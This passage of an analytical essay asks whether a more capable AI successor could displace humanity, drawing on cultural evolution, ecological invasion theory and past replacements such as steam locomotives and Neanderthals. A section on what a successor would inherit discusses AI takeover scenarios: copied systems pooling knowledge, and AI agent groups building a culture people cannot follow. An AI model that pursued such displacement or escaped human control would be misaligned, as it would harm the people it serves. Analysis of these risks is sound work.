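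None of this shows how the methods began. Boyd and colleagues describe one case with a recorded beginning, which involved reasoning, copying and luck. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to steady his kayak enough to fire a gun from it. He trailed a line behind it, which failed, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder, which worked badly. Younger hunters made even worse copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The plates worked there, and over the next 50 years hunters improved the design into a proper keel.

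### Stranded explorers and lost tools

Newcomers have often failed to adapt. In 1845 John Franklin left Britain with two well-equipped ships and three years of food to look for the Northwest Passage, a sea route north of Canada. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. His men had about two years to learn how to live there, and all of them died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island starting in 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dogs, and then completed the first voyage through the passage.

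The comparison is not entirely fair, since Franklin had well over a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had six. It is still good evidence that intelligence is not enough without local knowledge. But acquiring that knowledge also takes intelligence, since a chimpanzee that spent two winters with the Netsilik would have learned almost none of what Amundsen did.

Small groups have also lost techniques. In the 1820s an epidemic among the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland killed many of the older people who knew how to make things, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their belongings. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows. They were presumably as intelligent as before, and they remembered that these things existed, but they could not make them, and their numbers fell. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862 and showed them how, they took up the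 tools at once and the population grew.

Boyd and colleagues add the theoretical point that copying helps a whole population only if it also improves what there is to copy, for example because each generation starts with the previous generation's bow and makes it slightly better. Copying spreads because it takes less effort than finding things out. But as it spreads, more people copy other copiers, and what they learn goes out of date as conditions change. Without improvement in what is copied, copying keeps spreading until copiers do no better than people who learn for themselves, and the average person is then no better off than if nobody copied.

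### Children and apes on the same tests

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If humans are instead specialized for learning from others, children should pull ahead on social tasks first. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who were too young to have learned much from school or books.

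The children, chimpanzees and orangutans all got the same 16 tasks. Some concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger or using a stick to reach something. The rest were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying and failing to do. On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees were both right about 68 percent of the time and the orangutans about 59 percent. On the social tasks, the children were right about 74 percent of the time and the apes 33 to 36 percent.

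The children had the advantages of being tested by a member of their own species and of having used language for about a year. The apes had grown up in close contact with people, which reduces the first advantage but does not remove it. The chimpanzees had the advantage of age. They were ten years old on average, so equal scores on the physical tasks do not mean that the two species have equal ability as adults. Herrmann and colleagues think that children later outperform the apes because of what they learn from other people, but nobody can raise a child without culture to test this.

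The result counts against the idea that humans are just apes with more of everything. Individual minds are still part of the explanation, because a talent for learning from others belongs to individuals and has a biological basis. *The origins of human cumulative culture* suggests that culture led to greater intelligence, rather than the other way around, as is usually assumed. Most of the mental abilities once thought unique to humans have been found in weaker form in other species, and they may have grown so strong in humans because people already depended on culture to find food.

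### How fast humans spread

Perreault (2026), in *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*, estimated how long the human expansion would have taken without culture. He collected range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammals and grouped the species into genera, families and orders. He measured how the area a group covers relates to its age, its number of species and the variety of its body sizes. From these relationships he calculated that a typical group of mammals would need 88 million years, and would split into about 2,200 species, to cover as much land as humans do, according to Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*.

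Humans did it as one species in about 300,000 years, roughly 300 times as fast. If we count from the lasting expansion out of Africa, which began only 50,000 to 60,000 years ago, humans were well over a thousand times as fast. The grey wolf, the next most widespread mammal species, covers half as much land.

Perreault attributes the gap between humans and other mammals to culture, but his method measures only the gap's size. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter and took no part in the research, agrees that culture was probably a key to human success, but cautions that the cause could be cooperation, language, individual intellect or some combination of them. He is right that the range maps cannot settle the question. A species whose members were intelligent enough to reinvent clothing and shelter in every new place, without learning from one another, would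 leave the same map. That explanation is unlikely given the evidence from stranded explorers and the fact that each human group knows how to live in its own surroundings and few others.

Perreault's earlier work supports the idea that culture can change fast enough to explain human dominance. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), he compared rates of change in human technology and in animals' bodies. Both rates look faster when measured over short periods, which exaggerates the pace of recent technology, but culture still changed faster after he corrected for this.

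The timing of the expansion is a separate clue. In *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025) matched 479 dated traces of human occupation across Africa, from between 120,000 and 14,000 years ago, to the climate and vegetation of their time. They then compared a statistical model in which people could live in the same range of conditions throughout with one in which that range could change. Because recent sites survive better than old ones, the team drew 100 random samples with the dates spread evenly. The model with a changing range did clearly better in 91 of them.

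From about 70,000 years ago, people moved further into both forests and deserts. This expansion peaked about 50,000 years ago, when the ancestors of most people now living outside Africa were leaving the continent. By then, *Homo sapiens* had existed for some 250,000 years. Hallett and colleagues doubt that one invention or a sudden gain in intelligence caused the expansion, because complex weapons and signs of symbolic thought are older. Andrea Manica, a member of the team, told The New York Times (2025) that it "probably was not just one magical adaptation". He speculated that people who moved into harsher environments met more of their neighbours, learned from them and could then move further still.

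That fits the cultural account well, though the data record where people lived, not how they thought. A mutation that made people more creative could therefore have left the same pattern. But *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* points out that Neanderthal culture also seems to have begun changing faster at about the same time, and Neanderthals would have had the mutation only if they got it by interbreeding.

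### How many people it takes to keep a skill

If culture matters this much, the number of people who share it should matter too. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) presents a simple model of this idea. In each generation, *N* learners try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short because the skill is hard, but a few surpass that person through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them.

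Let α stand for how far the most common result falls below the example, and β for how widely the results spread. Henrich assumes that they follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the upper side. The best of *N* results from such a curve lies, on average, β(0.577 + ln *N*) above the curve's peak, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average skill of the group therefore changes in each generation by

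−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

The first term is what copying loses, and the second is what a large group gains from its luckiest or most inventive member. The two cancel out when

*N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

For a skill with α/β = 8, this gives e^7.423, or about 1,670 learners. A group smaller than this gradually loses the skill, and a larger one improves it. A harder skill, with α/β = 9, needs about 4,550 learners, and an easier one, with α/β = 7, about 620.

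The formula can also account for individual intelligence. Cleverer learners would lose less when they copy, which lowers α, or would experiment more effectively, which raises β. If this reduced α/β from 8 to 4, a group of 31 could keep a skill that would otherwise need 1,670 people. So in the model that did most to link culture to population size, better minds can make up for a very large number of people. This weakens any argument based on the model that a more intelligent successor would gain little.

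### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, whereas Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more. At one site, the ratio of bone tools to stone tools fell from 1 to 3 about 7,000 years ago to 1 to 15 about 4,000 years ago, and bone tools vanished soon after. Fish bones disappeared from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and Europeans later found that the idea of eating fish disgusted the Tasmanians.

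Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) gives the island's population as about 4,000 in the 18th century. If all 4,000 had learned from one another, they could have kept any skill with α/β below about 8.9 and would have slowly lost anything harder. This agrees with Henrich's reading of the record, in which simple stone tools improved a little while more complex equipment disappeared. But the 4,000 included children and belonged to several societies, so the number of learners was smaller. Also, no one can measure α or β for a tool that people stopped making thousands of years ago.

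Archaeologists disagree about what happened as well as why. One has suggested that the fish bones came from seals' stomachs and that Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich answers that a coastal people who never took up fishing would be just as puzzling. Tasmanians probably used some of their bone tools to make warm clothing, and they may have stopped making the tools because they needed less warm clothing after the ice age.

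*Cumulative cultural evolution and demography* objects to the model's assumptions about how skill is distributed, and these assumptions do strongly affect the result. Going from 1,000 learners to 10,000 raises the expected best result by about 1.8 standard deviations with Henrich's curve, but by only about 0.6 with an ordinary bell curve, which has a thinner tail. Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, dropped the assumption that everyone can learn from everyone else. When each person knows only a realistic number of others, total population size usually has little effect, and the size of personal networks and the accuracy of copying matter more.

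Krist Vaesen and other critics argued in 2016 that population size stops mattering if people learn only from their parents or copy what is common. They also pointed to studies that found no link between a population's size and the complexity of its tools. In reply, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues noted in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If learners copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time, the formula is multiplied by *p*. Skill then rises or falls more slowly, but the critical number of learners stays the same unless *p* is zero. They cite experiments in which larger groups kept or improved skills better than small ones. In response to the studies that found no link, they say the relevant number is how many people actually share information, which a census does not show.

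That answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because archaeologists cannot establish who learned from whom. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little depends on it. The Polar Inuit are a better case, because the cause of the loss is known and the tools came back as soon as someone could teach people to make them. The evidence supports the view that skills survive through accurate copying and contact between people, but it gives much less support to any particular number.

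### What a successor would inherit

So culture explains much of human dominance, though it needed unusual minds to begin. A successor smarter than a person would therefore not necessarily be more powerful than humanity. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American of today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what other people have discovered and from a society that lets him use it. Grace also notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She concludes that we should not expect a machine somewhat smarter than one person to outdo an effort on that scale.

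The online essay *Limits to Learning* goes further, arguing that data limits what any single mind can do, however good it is. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience at the board game Go within days, but it could produce almost unlimited data by playing against itself. According to the essay, a machine could not practice taking over the world this way. It would have to learn through trial and error, and people could see its failures. The essay overstates its case when it calls the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees "small to none", which is hard to reconcile with children scoring twice as high as apes on social tasks. Its argument about trial and error is stronger, although in some fields, such as mathematics and programming, a machine can check its own work quickly and easily.

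The reply to both is that an AI system, unlike Alice, would start with much of the culture that took humans thousands of years to build, because developers train these systems on a large part of what people have written. Developers can also copy a trained system in full, as many times as there are computers to run it, whereas a human expert's skill is lost when the expert dies unless someone else has spent years learning it. The copies can then share what they learn, by message or through further training. Grace accepts much of this. Her best guess is that AI systems would easily beat humans at using shared knowledge and at coordinating, which could leave them better placed than a comparison of individual intelligence suggests.

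In Henrich's formula, exact copying makes α zero because nothing is lost, but it also makes β zero because nothing new appears. The formula then gives no change, however many copies there are. A million identical systems doing identical things are in effect one learner. To improve on what they inherit, they would have to try different things, find out which work and pass on the results. Getting them to do this is an engineering problem that looks much easier to solve than human forgetfulness and death.

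Systems trained on text may also inherit less than it seems. Grace points out that people learn a good deal from habit, from working beside others and from objects such as factories, whose owners often could not explain how everything in them works. The Polar Inuit knew what a kayak was but could not build one. Systems trained on text have far more information than the Inuit had, including plans, manuals and films of people at work, but they will still have to learn some skills by doing.

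The cultural account also changes how much being first matters. *Limits to Learning* agrees with Bostrom that humans were "simply first", and adds that culture then grew too fast for any other species to catch up. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* describes a feedback that could have this effect. A large population supports more culture, which makes the population larger still, while a small population with little culture can stay small indefinitely. This head start protects humans from a species that would have to build its own culture from nothing, but much less from machines that learn from human culture.

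Humans keep some protection because power in a society depends on access as well as knowledge. People can decide whether an AI system may own property, sign contracts or keep what it earns. Grace expects that an AI system's work would ordinarily be sold, the money would go to its owners, and its discoveries would add to knowledge that humans also use. Human ability *H* in the earlier inequality would then rise along with the successor's ability *S*. Both have to be measured for whole societies with their tools, so a single machine slightly smarter than a person would fall far short of *H*, though a very large number of them working and learning together might come close. *Limits to Learning* argues that the real danger is groups of AI agents that run part of the economy and build up their own culture, which people cannot follow.

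## When a stronger newcomer displaces an established species

Ecologists can calculate how much protection a species gets from already being established, which is *P* in the inequality *S* − *H* > *P*, where it had no assigned value. In ecology, *P* depends on how strongly two species suppress each other, and it can be large, zero or negative.

### Competitive exclusion

The simplest rule about rival species is competitive exclusion. When two species depend on the same limiting resource, the better competitor eventually eliminates the other. The Russian biologist Georgy Gause tested this in the 1930s by growing single-celled organisms together, and found that species with similar needs could not go on sharing a container. In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, Garrett Hardin (1960) summarized the rule as "Complete competitors cannot coexist", though he admitted that all four words were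 ambiguous. His version applies when two populations that do not interbreed occupy the same niche in the same place, and one multiplies at least slightly faster than the other.

Hardin illustrated the rule with an imaginary bank that has only two depositors. It pays one 2 percent interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes away one million, in proportion to what each holds. Eventually the depositor with the higher rate has all the money. But if both start with the same amount and the bank pays interest once a year, that depositor needs about 47,000 years to hold 99 percent, so such a small advantage decides the outcome only if nothing else changes for a very long time.

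The principle is also hard to test, because if two similar species go on living together, an ecologist can always conclude that they differ in some way nobody has noticed. Hardin accepted this and argued that scientists test whole theories, never one law by itself. Simha (2022) criticized Hardin's justification for the principle, which drew on the conventional economic picture of individuals competing for profit in an open market. The mathematics doesn't need that picture, but the criticism is a reason not to read the principle as a general law that the superior party wins.

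Whether a more capable successor would displace humans depends most on whether the two compete for the same resources. The number of species that can stably coexist is normally no larger than the number of resources they compete for (Cui, Marsland and Mehta, 2024, *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*). A newcomer that lives on something else could be better than the established species at almost everything and still not displace it. Even species that seem to need the same resources often coexist. Ecologists have long been puzzled that lakes and seas hold many kinds of microscopic algae that all compete for the same few scarce nutrients.

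### The invasion rule

An experiment Hardin described is hard to reconcile with the idea that one species is always the better competitor. For more than ten years, Thomas Park and his colleagues kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but the survivor varied under some conditions, however carefully the researchers controlled the environment. Possibly each species harmed the other more than it harmed its own members, so whichever gained a lead in numbers went on to eliminate the other.

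The Lotka-Volterra equations, the standard model of two competing species, make this idea exact. Let *N*₁ be the number of incumbents and *N*₂ the number of newcomers. Each species has a growth rate per head, *r*, when nothing crowds it. The coefficient *a*₁₂ measures how much each newcomer slows the growth of the incumbents, *a*₁₁ how much each incumbent slows the growth of its own kind, and so on. Then

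d*N*₁/d*t* = *N*₁(*r*₁ − *a*₁₁*N*₁ − *a*₁₂*N*₂)

d*N*₂/d*t* = *N*₂(*r*₂ − *a*₂₁*N*₁ − *a*₂₂*N*₂).

Incumbents living alone increase until crowding cancels their growth, which happens at *N*₁ = *r*₁/*a*₁₁. If a few newcomers now arrive, their growth rate per head is *r*₂ − *a*₂₁*r*₁/*a*₁₁. They increase only if this is positive, or in other words if

(*r*₂/*r*₁) × (*a*₁₁/*a*₂₁) > 1.

Now suppose that the newcomers have filled the place, at *N*₂ = *r*₂/*a*₂₂, and only a few incumbents remain. By the same reasoning, those few dwindle to nothing if

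(*r*₂/*r*₁) × (*a*₁₂/*a*₂₂) > 1.

Ecologists usually rewrite these conditions with two quantities that are easier to interpret. Niche overlap compares the harm the species do to each other with the harm they do to themselves:

ρ = √(*a*₁₂*a*₂₁ / *a*₁₁*a*₂₂).

At ρ = 0 the species ignore each other. At ρ = 1 a rival is on average as bad as one more of one's own kind, and above 1 it is worse. The fitness ratio, newcomer over incumbent, combines how fast each species grows with how well it tolerates crowding:

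κ = (*r*₂/*r*₁) × √(*a*₁₁*a*₁₂ / *a*₂₁*a*₂₂).

The left side of the newcomer's condition is κ/ρ, and the left side of the incumbent's is κρ. So the newcomer can invade only if κ > ρ, and the incumbent is lost only if κ > 1/ρ as well.

For example, suppose *r*₁, *a*₁₁ and *a*₂₂ all equal 1 and the two species harm each other equally. Then *a*₁₂ and *a*₂₁ both equal ρ, *r*₂ equals κ, and incumbents living alone settle at *N*₁ = 1.

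With ρ = 1.5 and κ = 1.4, the newcomer is 40 percent fitter, but a priority effect keeps it out. Its first arrivals have a growth rate of 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1, so they die out. If the newcomer had come first, it would have settled at 1.4, and the present incumbent would have had a growth rate of 1 − 1.5 × 1.4 = −1.1.

If κ rises to 1.6 while ρ stays at 1.5, the first newcomers grow at 0.1 instead of shrinking. Because κ is also above 1/ρ, which is about 0.67, the incumbent cannot recover once it is rare, and it disappears. A modest improvement in the newcomer is therefore enough to take the incumbent from safety to extinction, with no intermediate stage in which the two coexist stably.

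With ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1.6, the newcomer gets in easily, but 1/ρ is now 2, which is more than κ. Incumbents that become rare grow at 1 − 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.2, so they recover and both species persist. They settle at about 0.27 for the incumbent and 1.47 for the newcomer. Ecologists call this coexistence, though the incumbent has lost nearly three-quarters of its numbers. Two groups can therefore coexist on very unequal terms, as humans and gorillas do.

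Taking logarithms turns the invasion rule into the earlier inequality. The newcomer can establish itself if ln κ > ln ρ, where ln κ corresponds to *S* − *H* and ln ρ to the protection *P*. Being first protects the incumbent only when ρ is above 1. For Hardin's complete competitors, ρ equals 1, so being first gives no protection and the slightest advantage wins. When ρ is below 1, the protection is negative, and even a newcomer less fit than the incumbent can establish itself, although it then has more trouble displacing the incumbent.

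### How early arrival turns into protection

The simplest food model that Cui and colleagues describe doesn't explain an overlap above 1. In that model, each species most heavily depletes the foods that benefit it most, and the community always ends up in the same state, whatever order the species arrive in. Some other process is needed for arrival order to make a lasting difference.

Ecologists recognize two ways that early arrivals can affect later ones. *Bridging Ecology and Microbiomes* (Flores, Millard and Seekatz, 2025) applies both to the microbes that live in animals and plants. In niche pre-emption, early arrivals use up food, light or space before others get there. In newly hatched chicks, for example, harmless gut bacteria that settle early take the resources that *Salmonella* would need. In niche modification, early arrivals change the habitat. Some plants release chemicals that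 stunt later seedlings. But changes to the habitat can also help latecomers, including rivals, as when clover and its relatives add nitrogen to the soil.

In *The exotic species Senecio inaequidens pays the price for arriving late*, Delory, Weidlich and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of a short head start. *Senecio inaequidens*, or South African ragwort, is a yellow-flowered plant that has spread quickly across Europe. The team grew it in 40 greenhouse pots with either native European grasses or a mix of native grasses and legumes. They sowed *Senecio* three weeks before the natives in some pots, three weeks after them in others, and at the same time in the rest. They harvested all the plants 60 days after the first sowing.

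*Senecio* made up 96 percent of the plant weight above ground when it had the head start, 40 percent when everything began together, and under 0.6 percent when the natives had the head start. Late plants had less time to grow, so the team compared late *Senecio* plants with others of the same age that had started alongside the natives. The late ones still weighed 96 to 99 percent less. On the same comparison, native grasses that started behind *Senecio* weighed 77 to 93 percent less, and native legumes weighed 61 percent less. Late *Senecio* plants also contained less nitrogen, which suggests that the natives had already taken much of it, though the team could not be sure of the mechanism.

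A three-week head start mattered more in this experiment than any difference between native and invader. But the experiment covered only one generation of young plants in pots, so it can't show whether the early species would have persisted for years. In *Germination speed modulates priority effects*, van Steijn, Kardol and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting effects outdoors. They sowed ten fast-germinating and ten slow-germinating meadow species in large plots at two sites in Sweden, again with a three-week gap, and followed the plots for four years.

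At the northern site, the fast species took over everywhere except where the slow ones had been sown first, and the effect of sowing order was still visible in the final year. At the southern site, the fast species came to dominate regardless of sowing order. The priority effect was therefore strong at one site and very weak at the other, even though both had the same 20 species and the same head start. The northern site was more productive and had a shorter growing season, and either difference could explain the contrast.

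Nobody knows how often arrival order decides such contests in nature. Grainger, Letten and colleagues (2019) noted in *Applying modern coexistence theory to priority effects* that tests of the theory had focused on cases where the same species always wins, despite growing evidence that the winner often depends on which species arrived first.

### Invasions in a test tube

Bacteria breed fast enough for researchers to watch many invasions from start to finish. Li, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Niche and fitness differences determine invasion success and impact*, took eight species from a lake in an Atlanta park and grew them in test tubes, singly or in pairs. The team gave these residents 48 hours to settle in, then added a small dose of one of three outside species and waited another 48 hours. They tested each invader in 108 tubes. One established itself in all 108, another in 94 and the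 third in 37.

The team had separately measured how much each invader and each resident slowed the other's growth. If both slowed each other strongly, their niches overlapped heavily. If one was slowed much more than the other, it was less fit. The difference in niches best predicted whether an invader became established, while the difference in fitness best predicted how much the invader changed the resident populations.

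These results roughly match the invasion rule. Low overlap makes it easier for an invader to enter, and its fitness then matters a great deal for what happens to the residents. So a newcomer's easy arrival is poor evidence that it will displace any of them. But the residents had a 48-hour head start in every tube, so we can't tell from the results how much the head start itself mattered. The communities also had only one or two species, which makes them much simpler than any natural community.

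Among gut bacteria, arriving first can help a strain even when it doesn't exclude its rivals. In *Akkermansia muciniphila*, which lives only in the mucus lining of the gut, one strain can keep another out. Strains of *Bacteroides vulgatus* have a wider choice of food and live side by side. According to *Experimental evaluation of ecological principles to understand and modulate the outcome*, the *B. vulgatus* strain that arrived first still reached higher numbers, and arriving early could make up for lower fitness.

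### Misjudging a newcomer

κ compares two particular species in one habitat, and a species that does well alone may do badly alongside a competitor. People who apply these ideas loosely tend to overlook this and treat "more capable" as if it meant "fitter". *Consequences of phenological shifts are determined by the number of generations* describes new experiments with the two flour beetle species that Park used. *Tribolium confusum* reached higher numbers when each species lived alone, but *Tribolium castaneum* could wipe it out by arriving early.

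Fitness also changes with the surroundings. In *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species*, Johnson and Williams (2020) grew sea blush, a wildflower native to Canada, in pots with corn salad, a close relative from Eurasia, and varied the number of neighbours and the water supply. They calculated from seed counts that the native would exclude the newcomer in both wet and dry soil, but by a smaller margin in dry soil. Yet corn salad has long been common in the oak savannas where sea blush grows. The two plants rarely grow side by side there, and Johnson and Williams suspect that corn salad survives in patches that suit it better. An average over the whole savanna would hide these differences between patches. Similarly, intelligence would raise a successor's κ only as far as it helped the successor grow or resist competition in the conditions it met.

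People also often mistake a failed arrival for proof that the incumbent is safe. The invasion rule applies to a few newcomers who arrive once. Cui and colleagues point out that a species that fails when it is rare may succeed if it arrives in large numbers. In the example with ρ = 1.5 and κ = 1.4, small groups die out, but a single group about a tenth the size of the incumbent population would be enough to take over.

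Small groups can do it too if they keep coming. Suppose that newcomers arrive in the same example at a steady rate *m*. When there are *N*₂ of them, the incumbents settle at 1 − 1.5*N*₂, and putting this into the newcomers' equation gives a rate of change of

*m* − 0.1*N*₂ + 1.25*N*₂².

The middle term is the shrinkage that kept the newcomers out before. The last term is the easing of competition they get from having slightly reduced the number of incumbents. If *m* is more than 0.002, the total is positive whatever the value of *N*₂, and the newcomers take over. At that threshold, the newcomers arriving in the time uncrowded incumbents would need to multiply by about 2.7 equal 0.2% of the incumbent population. A steady supply of small groups can therefore displace an incumbent that could defeat each group separately.

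*Senecio* had many chances of this kind because, according to Delory and colleagues, its seeds repeatedly reached central Europe in sheep's wool from South Africa. Botanists first noticed it in Germany at the end of the 19th century, but it did not begin to spread across the country until nearly 80 years later, mainly from a population in Belgium. It needs open ground with little competition and does well along railway tracks. Established plants seem able to resist it, but only where nobody has cleared them away. An observer in 1950, after half a century in which it had failed to spread, could have wrongly concluded that European vegetation was able to keep it out.

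The calculations above also assume that the coefficients stay fixed, but they often change. *Priority effects can be explained by competitive traits* reports plant experiments in which the ranking of competitors that started together was a poor guide to their ranking when they arrived in sequence. The strongest competitors were a mixture of grasses, legumes and other plants when all the species started together, but were all legumes when the species arrived in sequence.

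Evolution can also change the coefficients. *Character displacement or priority effects* presents a model in which the first species to arrive adapts to its new home before a second arrives. Depending on when the second species arrives, the first either evolves to compete with it less, so that both survive, or has already become such a strong competitor that the second dies out. A delay before the second species arrives can therefore strengthen the first, provided that the first is the one adapting.

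If the newcomer improves faster than the incumbent, the incumbent's protection weakens over time. In the example with ρ = 1.5, every small group of newcomers dies out as κ rises from 1.0 towards 1.5. The incumbent loses nothing during this period, so nothing in its record shows that its protection is about to fail. A successor that people kept improving would be this kind of newcomer. But incumbents who understand the process can intervene. For example, ecologists restoring damaged grassland can sow native species before invaders arrive, which gives the natives a head start.

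## What past replacements show

Researchers can repeat a contest between two species in a greenhouse and reverse the order of arrival, but they can't do that with the replacements in the fossil record, in which one group became common over millions of years while another became rare. The newcomers may have been better than the incumbents, they may only have been more numerous, or some misfortune may have removed the incumbents first.

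One group's rise and another's fall do not show which of these happened, or even that the two groups competed. A group's share of species can fall even if it loses none. If it keeps the same 90 species while its neighbour grows from 10 species to 810, its share drops from 90 percent to 10. Even a real decline may not be due to competition, because a change of climate can harm one group and help another that never competed with it. Fossils seldom show whether two groups needed the same resources, and some periods and regions have left far more fossils than others.

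*The end of the line* (Strotz and Lieberman, 2023) lists what researchers would need to name competition as the main cause of an extinction. They would have to measure the traits the losing group's survival depended on and identify rivals that used the same resources in the same places at the same time. They would also need a nearly complete record of the losing group from origin to extinction and the date each rival appeared, and they would have to rule out other causes. Strotz and Lieberman think finding fossil groups that meet all these conditions is somewhere between very hard and impossible.

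### Dinosaurs and a change of vegetation

Dinosaurs evolved in the middle of the Triassic but did not dominate life on land until the Early Jurassic, some 30 million years later. One explanation is that they outcompeted their rivals through a more efficient physiology, better anatomy or different feeding habits. The other is that they filled roles that opened up when other animals declined or died out.

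The long delay counts against a simple version of the competitive account. In Hardin's bank example, even a tiny advantage settled the outcome in about 47,000 years, so a constant advantage over the same rivals for the same food should not have taken 30 million years to do so.

*Digestive contents and food webs record the advent of dinosaur supremacy* (Qvarnström, Vikberg Wernström and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs who ate what in five successive animal communities in what is now Poland. The team examined more than 500 fossil droppings, gut contents and pieces of vomit, along with bones with bite marks. Powerful X-ray scans showed beetles, fish scales and bone fragments inside some of the fossils. The team then matched the fossils to the animals that probably produced them.

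Dinosaurs took over in steps. At first, their omnivorous relatives replaced some other animals. One of these relatives, *Silesaurus*, ate mostly insects but also some fish and plants. Small meat-eating dinosaurs came next and lived on insects and fish. The main plant-eater was still *Lisowicia*, a giant mammal relative that fed mainly on conifers. Near the end of the Triassic, a changing climate altered the vegetation. Large plant-eating dinosaurs with broader diets, including even burnt plants, replaced the older plant-eaters, and meat-eating dinosaurs grew enormous once there was large prey to hunt.

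On this evidence, both accounts are partly right. A broad diet may have given dinosaurs little advantage until the vegetation changed, and a large one afterward. The ancestors of the long-necked dinosaurs lived in most of the rest of central Europe well before they appear at the Polish sites. *Lisowicia* and other incumbents may have kept them out, which would be a priority effect, but a climatic barrier could explain the delay equally well. Missing fossils are also weak evidence that an animal was absent. The sites cover a single region, and dinosaurs probably became dominant at different times in different places.

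### Winning contests without displacing the loser

Bryozoans, tiny aquatic animals that live in colonies, allow a more direct test. Many colonies spread like a crust over rocks and shells. When two meet, one often grows over the other, and fossils sometimes preserve this. Colonies of one group, the cheilostomes, routinely overgrow those of another, the cyclostomes. Cheilostomes also came to have more species than cyclostomes, so palaeontologists have long treated bryozoans as a standard case of displacement by a better competitor.

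In *When fossil clades 'compete'*, Lidgard, Di Martino and colleagues (2021) compiled 40,190 records of fossil species from the past 150 million years. Cheilostomes began to make up more than half of the species at a typical site about 85 to 75 million years ago. They overtook cyclostomes in the number of genera (groups of related species) worldwide about 77 to 69 million years ago.

The team then tested whether changes in one group helped predict later changes in the other, which economists call Granger causality. If cheilostomes were driving cyclostomes out, a burst of new cheilostome genera, or a larger cheilostome share at local sites, should have come before a rise in cyclostome extinctions or a drop in new cyclostome genera. The data supported neither link. The best-supported model linked the two groups' extinction rates, which tended to be high at the same time. Under simple displacement,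 we would expect something closer to the opposite, because cyclostomes should have faced less competition when cheilostomes were doing badly. The team did find very weak support for a model in which cheilostome extinctions led to more new cyclostome genera.

These methods could have missed a real effect, because a group's share of the species at a site is a poor measure of the share of contests it won, and the record divides into only 33 time intervals. But cyclostomes still exist at least 75 million years after cheilostomes overtook them, even though cheilostomes were the better competitors wherever two colonies met. The worldwide number of cyclostome genera has not gone into lasting decline either. Cyclostomes may avoid many encounters with cheilostomes through the way they reproduce and settle.

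### The disappearance of steam locomotives

Steam locomotives did disappear through competition, and the records are good enough to show how. Strotz and Lieberman chose them because they meet all the conditions that fossils rarely meet. Almost everything a locomotive does depends on its tractive effort, the force with which it can pull a train. A database gives this figure for about 16,000 types of locomotive, nearly all those ever built. Electric and diesel locomotives pulled the same trains on the same tracks. Other causes are easy to rule out, since coal stayed plentiful, engineers still know how to build steam engines, and rail freight kept growing.

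The average pulling power of steam locomotives showed no steady trend between 1829 and 1881, then rose until 1945 and fell afterwards. The rise began in the same year that the first electric tramway in a major city opened. The most powerful steam engines reached their limit around the First World War, when couplings could not withstand the strain and the largest engines had trouble fitting through tunnels. The weakest types began to disappear from 1921, probably because cars and new highways were taking over light traffic. Wartime controls and petroleum shortages delayed the switch to diesel and briefly revived steam, but steam locomotive production almost stopped after 1945.

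Steam engines became more powerful for about sixty years while their competitive position worsened. Competition may drive an incumbent's improvement, so better performance doesn't prove that the incumbent is safe from replacement.

The cause of the extinction is clearer than the date of the first response. One short tramway near Berlin is very unlikely to have changed what North American factories built the following year, and heavier trains would have needed more powerful engines even without electric competition.

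Strotz and Lieberman conclude that one group may replace another only when the two overlap almost completely and the incumbent cannot move into a new role. They suspect that competition in nature is usually more diffuse. Steam locomotives also differ from living things because they took no part in their own replacement. Railway companies compared costs and stopped ordering them. Their replacement is a better model for a more capable successor that employers and customers prefer to people than for one that fights people for territory.

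### Neanderthal replacement without an advantage

The Neanderthals are the closest known example of an intelligent incumbent being displaced by a successor. They had lived in Europe and western Asia for more than 300,000 years when modern humans spread there from Africa. By most estimates, the two overlapped for 10,000 to 15,000 years, though some put the overlap in Europe at only 5,000 or 6,000. Many researchers assume that modern humans had some advantage and look for it in their language, tools, diet or social life.

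Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, showed that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without having any advantage over them. Their model follows small bands of hunter-gatherers. Europe and the Levant (the eastern Mediterranean) have room for a fixed number of bands, *B*, all Neanderthal at the start, while Africa is full of modern human bands. At each step, one band in a region dies out at random and a copy of another band takes its place. Occasionally a band from Africa arrives in Europe and may fill the vacant place. If another band fills it, the arriving band dies out. A band's species never affects its chances.

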